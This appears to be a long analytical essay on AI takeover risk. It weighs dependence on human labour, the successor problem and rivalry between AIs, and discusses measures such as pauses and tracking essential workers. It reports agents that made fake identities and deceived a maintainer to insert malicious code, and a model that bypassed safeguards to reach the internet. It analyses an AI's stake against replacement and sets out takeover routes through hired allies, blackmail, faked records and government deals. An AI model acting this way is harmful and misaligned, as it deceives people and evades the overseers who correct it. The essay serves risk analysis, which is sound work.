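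These estimates are also closer to Lee's than they appear. He expects ten to twenty years between a fully capable prototype and a robot workforce of between 100 million and a billion. Growing from a million robots to a billion takes about ten doublings, which would take ten years if each doubling took one year and twenty if each took two. Lee's forecast is much later mainly because of how long he thinks engineers will need to develop the prototype. The industrial explosion estimates don't cover that period, because they begin after robots can do the work.

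### Scavenged parts and living machines

An AI might be able to survive without humans before it had a large robot industry. Suppose every human died at once and left behind an AI as capable as John von Neumann, running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could take more chips and panels from nearby houses and later from data centres, and each new set could run another copy of the AI. They could also build more robots from scavenged parts. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips might last for decades if the AI kept them cool and clean. The AI could use that time to rebuild chip-making with methods simpler than today's but too slow for a human business, such as using huge warehouses full of machines to draw circuits with electron beams.

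Critics of this scenario say that robots, solar panels and chips all depend on modern industry and would fail within weeks or months of its collapse. This seems right for equipment that runs on the public grid, because the power would fail first. It is less convincing for a chip with its own solar panel and battery. One critic who had assumed the AI would depend on the grid conceded that an off-grid AI could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

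The scenario still depends on two things that nobody has shown. Such an able AI would have to run on very little hardware, whereas today's best models use large data centres. The robots would also have to meet Zaccone and colleagues' condition using scavenged parts, with each robot building more than one replacement before it wore out. Students have built remote-controlled $20,000 robots that can cook a meal and vacuum, but repairing another robot's motors without human help is much harder. The route needs no new science, which makes it less speculative than the biological ones, but it would be a desperate gamble for an AI that could wait.

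Cotra thinks that AI might skip conventional robots. She imagines very intelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She doesn't think anyone can confidently call this very unlikely. Lee agrees that clever enough AIs would probably find some substitute for the human body, but thinks developing one might take decades.

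A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* gives a more detailed proposal. It starts with 1,000 artificial creatures the size of fruit flies, weighing one gram in total. Their number would double every two days, so after 100 days, or 50 doublings, they would weigh as much as ten billion 100-kilogram robots. They would then merge into large working bodies, in a process like a caterpillar's metamorphosis.

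The arithmetic is correct, but the biology is doubtful. One of the essay's defenders points out that metamorphosis changes a single animal and doesn't join millions together, and that large, complex organisms generally reproduce more slowly than small ones. The creatures would also need some way to receive instructions. Another commenter notes that evolution would favour disobedience, because any creature that stopped spending energy on the AI's projects would outbreed those that continued.

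Molecular machines made of tougher materials than living cells are even more speculative. Living things at least show that small machines can copy themselves from common materials, though not that anyone could design one to run a mine or make chips. For both biological and molecular machines, how long they would take to invent is therefore a more important unknown than how quickly they could double. If they could double in days, almost all of the delay would come from the research, and there is no production trend from which to estimate how long that would take.

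## Whether AI systems could take power while still needing human workers

Replacing human workers with machines could take decades, but AI systems might be able to take power before then. Human rulers have always depended on the work of the people they ruled. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states rely on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. Some totalitarian states have lasted for generations. An AI that needed miners and power-station engineers would have to keep them working, but it might manage that without giving them any say in how it ruled.

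### Ruling people whose work you need

British India shows how few people can rule a large population. In the early twentieth century, about a thousand senior officials, most of them British, ran the administration of a country of roughly 300 million people. They could do so because Indians did nearly all the work, including most of the soldiering and policing. In 1920 Mohandas Gandhi called on Indians to stop cooperating with the government by leaving its schools, courts and jobs. Huge numbers took part, but most soldiers, police and officials stayed at their posts. Gandhi called off the campaign in 1922 after protesters killed a group of policemen, and British rule lasted another 25 years.

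Rulers who depend on workers tend to make concessions to them. Kulveit and colleagues, citing the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, such investments helped bring about democracy after two generations. *Rentier states*, which live off sources such as oil revenue instead of taxes, have less reason to listen to their citizens. Needing workers therefore seems to affect how rulers treat people more than whether they can rule. If people had good wages and schools but no way to remove the AI systems in charge, a takeover would still have happened.

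The comparison with colonial rule is unreliable in at least two ways. Unlike an AI, colonial powers had their own soldiers from the start. A reader of Understanding AI makes a similar point about the European conquest of North America, arguing that the Europeans won because they brought guns and diseases, not because they were cleverer, and that without their tools they would have needed decades to make a gun. The second difference favours the AI, which could watch and instruct every worker individually, as no colonial administration could.

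### How an AI without a body could get help

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares AIs without bodies to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks we should worry about them even though they couldn't touch anything on Earth, because they could get people here to act for them.

People could respond by unplugging the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, especially if most of the servers were in a few places. The AIs would therefore want somewhere safe to run. A human ally could buy a property and rent servers for them, so that the site officially belonged to a person and the authorities had no obvious reason to interfere. Or the AIs could fake a company's records so that its servers seemed busy with its own projects. Once a site was dangerous enough, governments might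 hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small countries. Karnofsky offers these as speculative examples and doesn't claim that any one of them would work.

Paying people is the simplest way to get their help. Another reader of Understanding AI points out that anyone can earn money from a remote job and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit, and that an AI could do the same. If laws stopped AIs from spending money, an AI could break into someone's email and blackmail them instead. Karnofsky adds that AIs could threaten political or company leaders, or honestly promise allies better treatment after a takeover.

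AIs could also make a deal with a government for protection. The government already has soldiers, so the AIs would not need their own. It might well believe that it was the one using the AIs.

Lee replied to Karnofsky in the comments on his article that an AI trying to build an army would need permits and a workforce that asked no questions, and would have trouble finding a place to do it. A deserted island would need ports and an airport before anyone could build factories there, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could make light weapons, but a global war would also require heavy equipment.

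This is a good objection to secret weapons factories, but it doesn't apply to most of the work needed to keep AI systems running. A technician who repairs turbines does the same job whoever controls the power company, and has nothing suspicious to report. If AI systems gained power in some way that didn't require an army of robots, they could keep paying the people who already maintain their machines.

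People might also hand over authority step by step. In the scenario that Christiano considers most likely to end in catastrophe, AI systems already run warehouses, factories, data centres and investment firms. They write most code and would fight any war, and people who still make decisions rely on AI advice. Christiano compares what could happen next to a revolt or a coup. Each AI behaves while it expects the others to stop it from rebelling, but joins in if it expects them to rebel too. A war or another crisis could cause this switch by making it harder for people to notice and correct problems.

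In the world Christiano describes, AI systems run most services, so an AI would not need to recruit anyone. One of Lee's readers gives the example of a rogue AI that took over a mapping service and could send drivers wherever it liked. Lee replied that he had trouble seeing how anyone would get from traffic jams to world domination. His objection is fair for a single service, but Christiano is describing AI control of most services at once. Christiano thought people would probably have been fine if every system trained with present methods had turned on them when he gave his talk.

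### Experiments and incidents in which AI influenced people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Nearly 7,000 people had text conversations about British policy questions or giving to charity, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the policy questions, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters raised people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

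AI was also better at persuading people to donate. At the end of one experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

The AI systems' advantage on policy questions seems to have come from how much they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and false claims seemed to be about as effective as true ones.

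Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the conversation, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

An AI with these abilities might be better at getting someone to do one thing quickly than at keeping a workforce loyal for years. But it could talk to its workers every day, and the experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations would make the effect last. The stakes in the experiments were also very low. Giving part of a £1 bonus to a well-known charity is a much smaller commitment than helping an AI against one's own government, and people might be less persuaded by an AI once they knew its goals.

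AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that tried to manipulate people who had not agreed to take part. In July 2026, AISI was testing several models' hacking skills and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

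In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas raised the alarm. Two of the agent's accounts argued with him. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one of the agent's comments: "I don't think your warning is fair." The student didn't realise that he was arguing with an AI, and began to doubt himself. He then ran the code on an isolated system, asked Claude to help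 him assess it, and confirmed that he had been right.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and cannot yet say how far the agent understood that the people were real. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It failed because a careful person tested its claims. If an AI asked a worker to reroute a shipment or restart a pump, the worker might have no similar way to check the reason. An AI that contacted a thousand projects would also need only one careless maintainer, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

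### Cameras and earpieces

In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee accepts that an AI could run a whole society through cameras and earpieces, making all the important decisions itself, if enough people were willing. He says this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. If he is right, AI's dependence on human labour would protect people from extinction for at least a decade after it stopped protecting them from this kind of takeover. Lee doesn't think people would accept living this way, or at least hopes they wouldn't.

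Human workers' power to refuse to work would depend partly on how easily the AI could replace them. An engineer who is one of the few people able to fix a machine can stop a factory by staying at home. If the AI had the engineer's knowledge and could talk anyone through the repair, it could hire a replacement the next day.

Cotra worries that an AI could coerce or win over a workforce of only a few thousand. Paying a thousand people $1 million a year each, for example, would cost $1 billion a year, which a successful criminal business might manage. Paying ten million people at the same rate would cost $10 trillion, about a third of US annual output.

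A large human workforce would also be hard to deceive for long, because a plot gets much harder to keep secret as more people learn of it. The same is true of plots among AIs. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has an independent one in a thousand chance of reporting it. The chance that it stays secret is about 90 percent with 100 people, 37 percent with 1,000, and about 1 in 22,000 with 10,000. But these figures count only people who know enough to report something, and an AI could give each worker a small, innocent-looking part of the job. An AI that already ruled openly would not need secrecy.

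In reply to Cotra's case of a thousand workers, Lee argues that if an AI could get by with so few people, it could instead use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. If he is right, there might never be a long period in which AI systems could manage with a thousand people but not with none. Cotra's concern still seems right for an AI trying to keep a small site running for a few years, since it could do that without the whole supply chain.

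### What workers could refuse to do

At present, people could stop most AI systems by cutting off the power to data centres. Soldiers and police could also refuse to protect an AI ruler. Kulveit and colleagues note that a government's security forces can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. However persuasive an AI became, it would still face some risk of being stopped, because a few determined engineers can black out a region.

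But a blackout would hurt the people who caused it. When a member of Christiano's audience suggested that a large fraction of humanity would die if the power grid failed, Christiano thought it plausible. Workers could try to cut off only the data centres. That would be reasonable now, but it would do much more harm after AI systems had taken over deliveries, payments and hospital records. People might still be able to shut AI systems down for years after the harm from doing so had become too great to accept.

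Workers also have a coordination problem like the one Christiano describes among AIs. An AI might have to give in if all the engineers walked out together, but an engineer who walks out alone loses a job and achieves nothing, so each may stay because the others do. An AI could encourage this by paying well, reading workers' messages and making opponents feel alone. The two accounts that argued with the student in Texas had roughly that effect on him for a while.

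One of Lee's readers expects people to drop their political quarrels and unite as soon as they learn that an AI is manipulating them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks a split is also plausible. Workers and businesses whose income depends on AI could become "AI-loyalists", and people who had lost their jobs or independence to it could oppose them. A split seems more realistic, at least if the AI rewards its supporters.

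Jedlička's historical examples of resistance to machines are the Luddites, textile workers who broke power looms in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He says the direct impact of such episodes was often short-lived. But they may be a poor guide to what power-station engineers could achieve. Machines could replace the Luddites, who therefore had little to gain by just refusing to work, whereas an AI would still need the engineers. The British authorities could also send soldiers against the rioters. An AI ruler would need soldiers willing to take its side, or weapons that didn't need soldiers.

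A closer comparison may be the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, whose union demanded rules to protect them from AI. Jedlička suggests that highly skilled workers may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. But the writers were bargaining with human employers under laws that allowed them to strike, and an AI ruler might not bargain or respect a right to strike.

People could also deliberately preserve their leverage. To reduce the risk of takeover, Lee proposes keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure. One of his readers would go further and ban robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Another suggested allowing such robots only under an on-site operator, who might control up to ten of them. The first reader objected that inspectors could judge a robot's dexterity more easily than they could tell whether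 it had a wireless connection, but admits that a ban would have a huge economic cost, which would give every country a reason to cheat.

### Losing control without an attack

The AI systems discussed so far have deliberately sought power. Kulveit and colleagues describe *gradual disempowerment*, a process in which people could permanently lose control even if no AI ever planned a takeover.

The argument starts from why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that both need people to function. Companies have to pay workers, who then spend the money on things they want. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly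 content.

If AI did most of the work, these reasons would weaken even if nobody intended it. Companies and governments that kept people in charge would fall behind rivals that did not. Wages would shrink as a share of income, and a state that taxed AI companies' profits would depend less on its citizens, as states funded by oil do. Citizens might still vote, but for politicians who relied on AI to explain the law and how to change it.

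Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people are richer than ever but have less and less influence over what happens. In the worse one, people can no longer afford land, energy or even food, because AI-run businesses can pay more. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction. They argue that making each AI system do what its owner wants would not be enough to prevent it, since the owners would still be under pressure to replace people.

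This process would not always count as a takeover, because people might agree to every step and be happy with the result. It would become one if AI systems ended up making the important decisions and people wanted that power back but could not get it.

Dependence on human labour gives more protection here than it does against a deliberate seizure of power, because losing that dependence drives the process. If AI could do all office work but robots were still clumsy, electricians and miners might be scarce and well paid, and governments would have good reason to keep them happy. Even then, the protection would be incomplete, because ministers, judges and investors do mental work, and their decisions could pass to AI long before robots could do manual jobs such as repairing pipes. People would still have the power to stop the system, but few of them would understand how to run it.

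Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could struggle to stop this process even if they noticed it, because each part makes the others harder to resist. For example, voters might want laws to protect human jobs, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend that money on lobbying and on changing public opinion.

Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but neglect feedback that would slow it down, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. He says they treat people as passive, although earlier waves of machinery repeatedly provoked revolts. He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government keeps tighter control over how companies use AI.

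Jedlička argues convincingly that the process would not be smooth, but a revolt can fail. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict unrest and stop it before it spreads. Timing would therefore matter a great deal, since a general strike would be most effective before machines could do the strikers' jobs. Differences between countries would help only if the more cautious ones could stay cautious without falling too far behind in wealth and military strength.

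Christiano raises a different doubt, about whether it is bad for people to hand over so much. Most people already have no idea how an Amazon warehouse works, and trust that somebody runs it for sensible reasons. He doesn't think having an AI run it would be inherently worse, if people had good reason to trust the AI. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that the people who run warehouses today need customers with money to spend, and that an economy run by and for AI systems might not need them.

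## How the three constraints act together

An AI that planned to rule through human workers would still have a reason to wait for robots, because it would depend on those workers. But the threat of being replaced and the presence of rivals would give it reasons to act sooner. The three constraints can therefore weaken as well as reinforce one another.

### Why fear of replacement makes waiting harder

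At the growth rates discussed earlier, the total number of humanoid robots ever made would pass a billion between 2033 and 2051. AI companies, however, release a new leading model every few months, so a misaligned AI that cannot pass on its goals will probably be obsolete long before robots can run its supply chain. Such an AI would have to attempt a takeover while it still needs human labour, or give up on one.

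An AI that has solved the successor problem can wait longer to attempt a takeover, because it can leave the plan to successors with the same goals until machines can do the work it needs people for. An AI that hasn't solved the problem may make an earlier, weaker attempt. People would usually be better off facing the weaker attempt, because power-station staff, for example, would have a chance to stop an attempt that relied on them.

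Dependence on workers also reduces the number of AIs that have a reason to attempt a takeover. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that seeking power makes sense only for an AI that cares about a future distant enough for a takeover to succeed and then be useful to it. An AI whose only aim is to fetch coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that needs a year. If a takeover needs ten years of building robots to replace human workers, it is useless to an AI that cares only about this month. This is reassuring about full independence from humans, but less so about smaller grabs for power, because bribing a few technicians to keep a server running might benefit an AI within days.

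### Whether taking over is easier than self-improvement

An AI might also avoid the successor problem by taking over without improving itself first. KvmanThinking (2025), in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, argues that an AI clever enough to make itself stronger without changing its goals could probably take over already, so it would not need to improve itself. In a reply, Josh Snider agrees that the ability to take over will probably come first. He doubts that this helps people, because developers will have AIs work on self-improvement as soon as the AIs are capable of it.

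The comparison leaves out physical work. Aligning a successor requires computers and understanding, but a lasting takeover also requires people to run the power stations. Dependence on human labour therefore makes a takeover harder without making self-improvement much harder. KvmanThinking's claim is more plausible for an AI that would keep its human workers than for one that would kill them.

Another participant, faul_sname, doubts that caution about successors would survive among many AIs. If 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build a stronger successor, the hundredth will build it, either because it doesn't care whether the successor shares its goals or because it wrongly thinks the successor will. KvmanThinking answers that any AI with goals would care. In response, faul_sname says that today's AI agents, if asked to speed up a program for graphics chips, will reorder the calculations and test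 the result. They are very unlikely to ask whether the program will help train a competitor.

That matches how agents at Anthropic and OpenAI seem to behave when they work on models that may replace them. It also shows how rivalry could undo the protection the successor problem offers, since with more AIs, it is more likely that one is careless. The 99 cautious AIs would then face a stronger AI with different goals, and might act before the hundredth finishes building it.

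### Rivals with and without robots

While robots are scarce, rivalry between AIs can make human workers more powerful. Rival AIs that rely on the same grid and chip factories would all lose from a war that destroyed those facilities. If the AIs also competed for the same engineers, the engineers could demand better terms or refuse to work for an AI they feared.

But competition also gives companies a reason to replace those engineers with robots, so it shortens the period in which AI needs people. The result depends on which changes come first, as three scenarios show.

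| Scenario | Constraint that binds | Outcome it delays | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. One leading AI, few robots | Dependence on human labour | Extinction | Robots that can run the supply chain |
| B. Several rivals, few robots | Rivalry, and dependence on human labour | Rivalry delays loss of control; dependence delays extinction | For rivalry, a deal among the AIs or a decisive lead; for dependence, robots |
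| C. Several rivals, many robots | Rivalry | Loss of control and extinction, if some AIs have a reason to protect people | A deal among the AIs or a decisive lead |

In scenario A, the leading AI is so far ahead that no other AI can stop it. If it can already rule through human workers, none of the three constraints delays loss of control, though the workers might still defeat the takeover attempt. If it needs a stronger successor to win, it has to wait until it can trust one or risk using one it can't yet trust. Either way, to keep running, it has to keep enough people alive to maintain it.

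Scenario B is closest to the world of late 2026, in which the leading companies are weeks or months apart and few humanoid robots replace workers. Rival AIs may expose or block one another's plots. An AI that expects to be replaced may still try early, but it would have to overcome both its rivals and the human workers it depends on. If the AIs instead agreed to work together against people, the world would become much like scenario A, with humans out of power but still needed.

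Human labour no longer protects anyone in scenario C, so if rivalry between the AIs breaks down, people could lose control and die at around the same time. If the AIs collude before the robots arrive, people may have years to win back some power by using their value as workers. Competition is one of the main reasons to build the robots, so it tends to turn scenario B into scenario C.

The middle column leaves out the successor problem, but that problem affects how long rivalry lasts. The first AI able to trust a much stronger successor could gain a decisive lead, which would end the rivalry, the only constraint left in scenario C.

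### Bargains with AIs that fear their successors

An AI whose successor might work against it shares an interest with people. If the next model's goal is to fill the world with pencils, that is bad for humans and for an AI whose goal is to make paper clips. Humans and the current AI might agree to delay building the next model until somebody knows how to control it.

The AI could offer to point out weaknesses in its developer's safety tests, report plots by other AIs and help with alignment research. In return, people could offer to delay its replacement, preserve its parameters and let it use some computing time as it liked. A believable promise to keep running the AI would also make it less willing to risk building its own successor. In the earlier illustration, removing the risk of replacement raised the confidence it needed to do so from 2 to 10 percent.

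Trust is the main difficulty. The AI may be unable to tell whether the company is secretly training a successor, and one company's promise does not bind the others. People cannot tell whether the AI's warnings are honest or meant to gain time for a plot. The company might also find it cheaper to train the AI to stop objecting.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a legal solution. In their initial model, people and AIs each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both attack. The threat of punishment does not deter the AI, because it already expects its owner to delete or retrain it.

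A law against deleting AIs might help, but only under some assumptions. Suppose people still make the AI work for them but treat it better. The AI obeys if it gets more than the 1,000 it could expect from fighting, and people accept this if they keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. Both conditions can be met if the two sides have 5,000 to divide, but not if they have 3,999. The AI might also expect people to repeal the law later. Salib and Goldstein warn of a *Thucydides Trap*, in which the side that is stronger now attacks because it expects to be weaker later.

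One proposal would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over harms, as corporations can. A contract not to start a war would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small trades, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. In the proposal's model, each trade is worth 3 units to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

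The AI has to expect to be around for all those trades. If there is a chance p, after each trade, that a rival or a replacement ends the relationship, the AI's expected total is

3 / p

This exceeds 5,000 only if p is below 0.06 percent. With one trade a day, the AI could accept at most about a 20 percent chance each year of losing its trading partner or its own place. Salib and Goldstein leave this discounting out of their simple model and say that adding it would generally just mean more trades are needed. That is true if the discount is small, but above a p of 0.06 percent no number of trades is enough.

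Rivalry and frequent replacement therefore make a bargain harder to sustain, while dependence on human labour makes it easier. If an AI would lose most of its workers by attacking, an attack might be worth only 2,000 to it. The AI would then prefer trade even if the relationship had about a 42 percent chance of ending each year.

Trade also does not rule out fighting. An AI that expects people to attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading, and people face the same choice. The legal rights create a peaceful equilibrium, but each side has to believe the other will choose it.

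People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could still sell their labour even after AIs surpass humans at every task, because an AI's time might be so valuable that it would rather pay people to do less important work. This principle, *comparative advantage*, explains why a surgeon who types quickly may still hire a typist. But it does not guarantee a living wage. If the land and energy that support a worker are worth more to the AI than the work, people could be priced out, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

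An AI with property could also buy robots, ending the dependence on human labour that made people useful partners. Salib and Goldstein think there is less danger than it seems of AIs using their rights to gain power. They add that AIs with property would have something to lose, so fines could deter them. Fines work only while courts are stronger than the AIs they fine, so the proposal to give AIs rights is most useful early, when companies have the least reason to give up ownership of their models.

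### Whether people would use a delay

AI companies slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after the August restrictions on Astra, because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing improvements in AI so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and seeking cooperation with China.

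On 30 November, Anthropic announced its longest delay so far. It postponed its next model's pre-training, the costly first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities, from November until at least January. Unlike OpenAI's delay in September, this one did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

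Anthropic seems to be using the time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following. The company has also fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. But smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the delay. At OpenAI in August, other models were soon using most of the computing power freed by the restrictions on Astra, which suggests that this effect can be large.

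Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to improve later ones. This directly targets self-improvement, but research continues with the old model in the meantime. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of w days costs only

w × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model speeds up research by 25 percent, a 14-day wait delays progress by about 3 days, and a 90-day wait would delay it by 18. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. The article attributes the shorter wait to competition and investors. The rule would be more useful if each new model sped up research much more. If a model tripled the speed, the 14-day wait would set progress back by more than 9 days.

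In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants a law requiring risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

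Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown after the September essay, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

A six-week delay could give a company time to fix its security, but it is short compared with the years in which AI may still need human workers. Because the constraints mostly act at the same time, those six weeks would not postpone a takeover that another constraint is already delaying for longer.

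Anthropic's measures also don't slow the automation of physical work. If AI companies paused for two years while robot production kept tripling every year, factories would be making nine times as many robots a year when the pause ended. The real increase would probably be smaller, because poor AI would hold back robot sales during the pause if Cotra is right that software is the main obstacle. The next generation of AI might be easier to trust, but it would also depend less on human labour.

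Commercial pressure discourages both kinds of delay. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, which UA.News calls the largest initial public offering in history, and its new shareholders expect growth. Anthropic gave up part of its lead by delaying a model, but a chip maker that refused to automate would be at a disadvantage for as long as its rivals used robots.

### Keeping and tracking the constraints

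The cheapest measure may be to count the people AI systems depend on, as Cotra proposes. To be useful, the count should also estimate how long the systems would run if particular groups stopped work, because ten million chip workers protect humanity differently from ten thousand power workers. A government could repeat the count every year and set in advance a number that would trigger limits on further automation. Companies would have to share commercial secrets, and a detailed map of essential workers would help anyone who wanted to bribe or attack them. Publishing totals but not names or locations would reduce that risk.

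Evaluators inside companies could track the successor problem. They might measure how much of a company's research AI leads, and check whether the company observes a waiting period before letting a new model work on its successor. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full, employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who cannot see the training plans would struggle to enforce a waiting period.

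A more expensive measure would be to keep people trained for jobs that machines could take over. For example, paying 100,000 power, repair and chip workers $100,000 a year each would cost $10 billion a year, about an eighth of what Anthropic raised in November. Slower production could cost far more than the wages. The workers would also need regular practice on real equipment to keep their skills. The ban on dexterous robots that one of Lee's readers proposed would protect human leverage more firmly but cost much more.

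Keeping several AI developers close in capability would preserve rivalry between their AIs but would tighten the race between the developers. A delay by the leader alone, such as Anthropic's, lets others catch up. This makes dominance by one developer less likely, but it also gives the others more influence over how carefully the industry proceeds. A limit shared by all developers would ease the race more, if somebody could verify it.

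Human leverage also depends on people being able to shut AI systems down without causing a disaster. Hospitals and banks would need ways to work without AI and would have to practise them often enough to keep a shutdown a real option.
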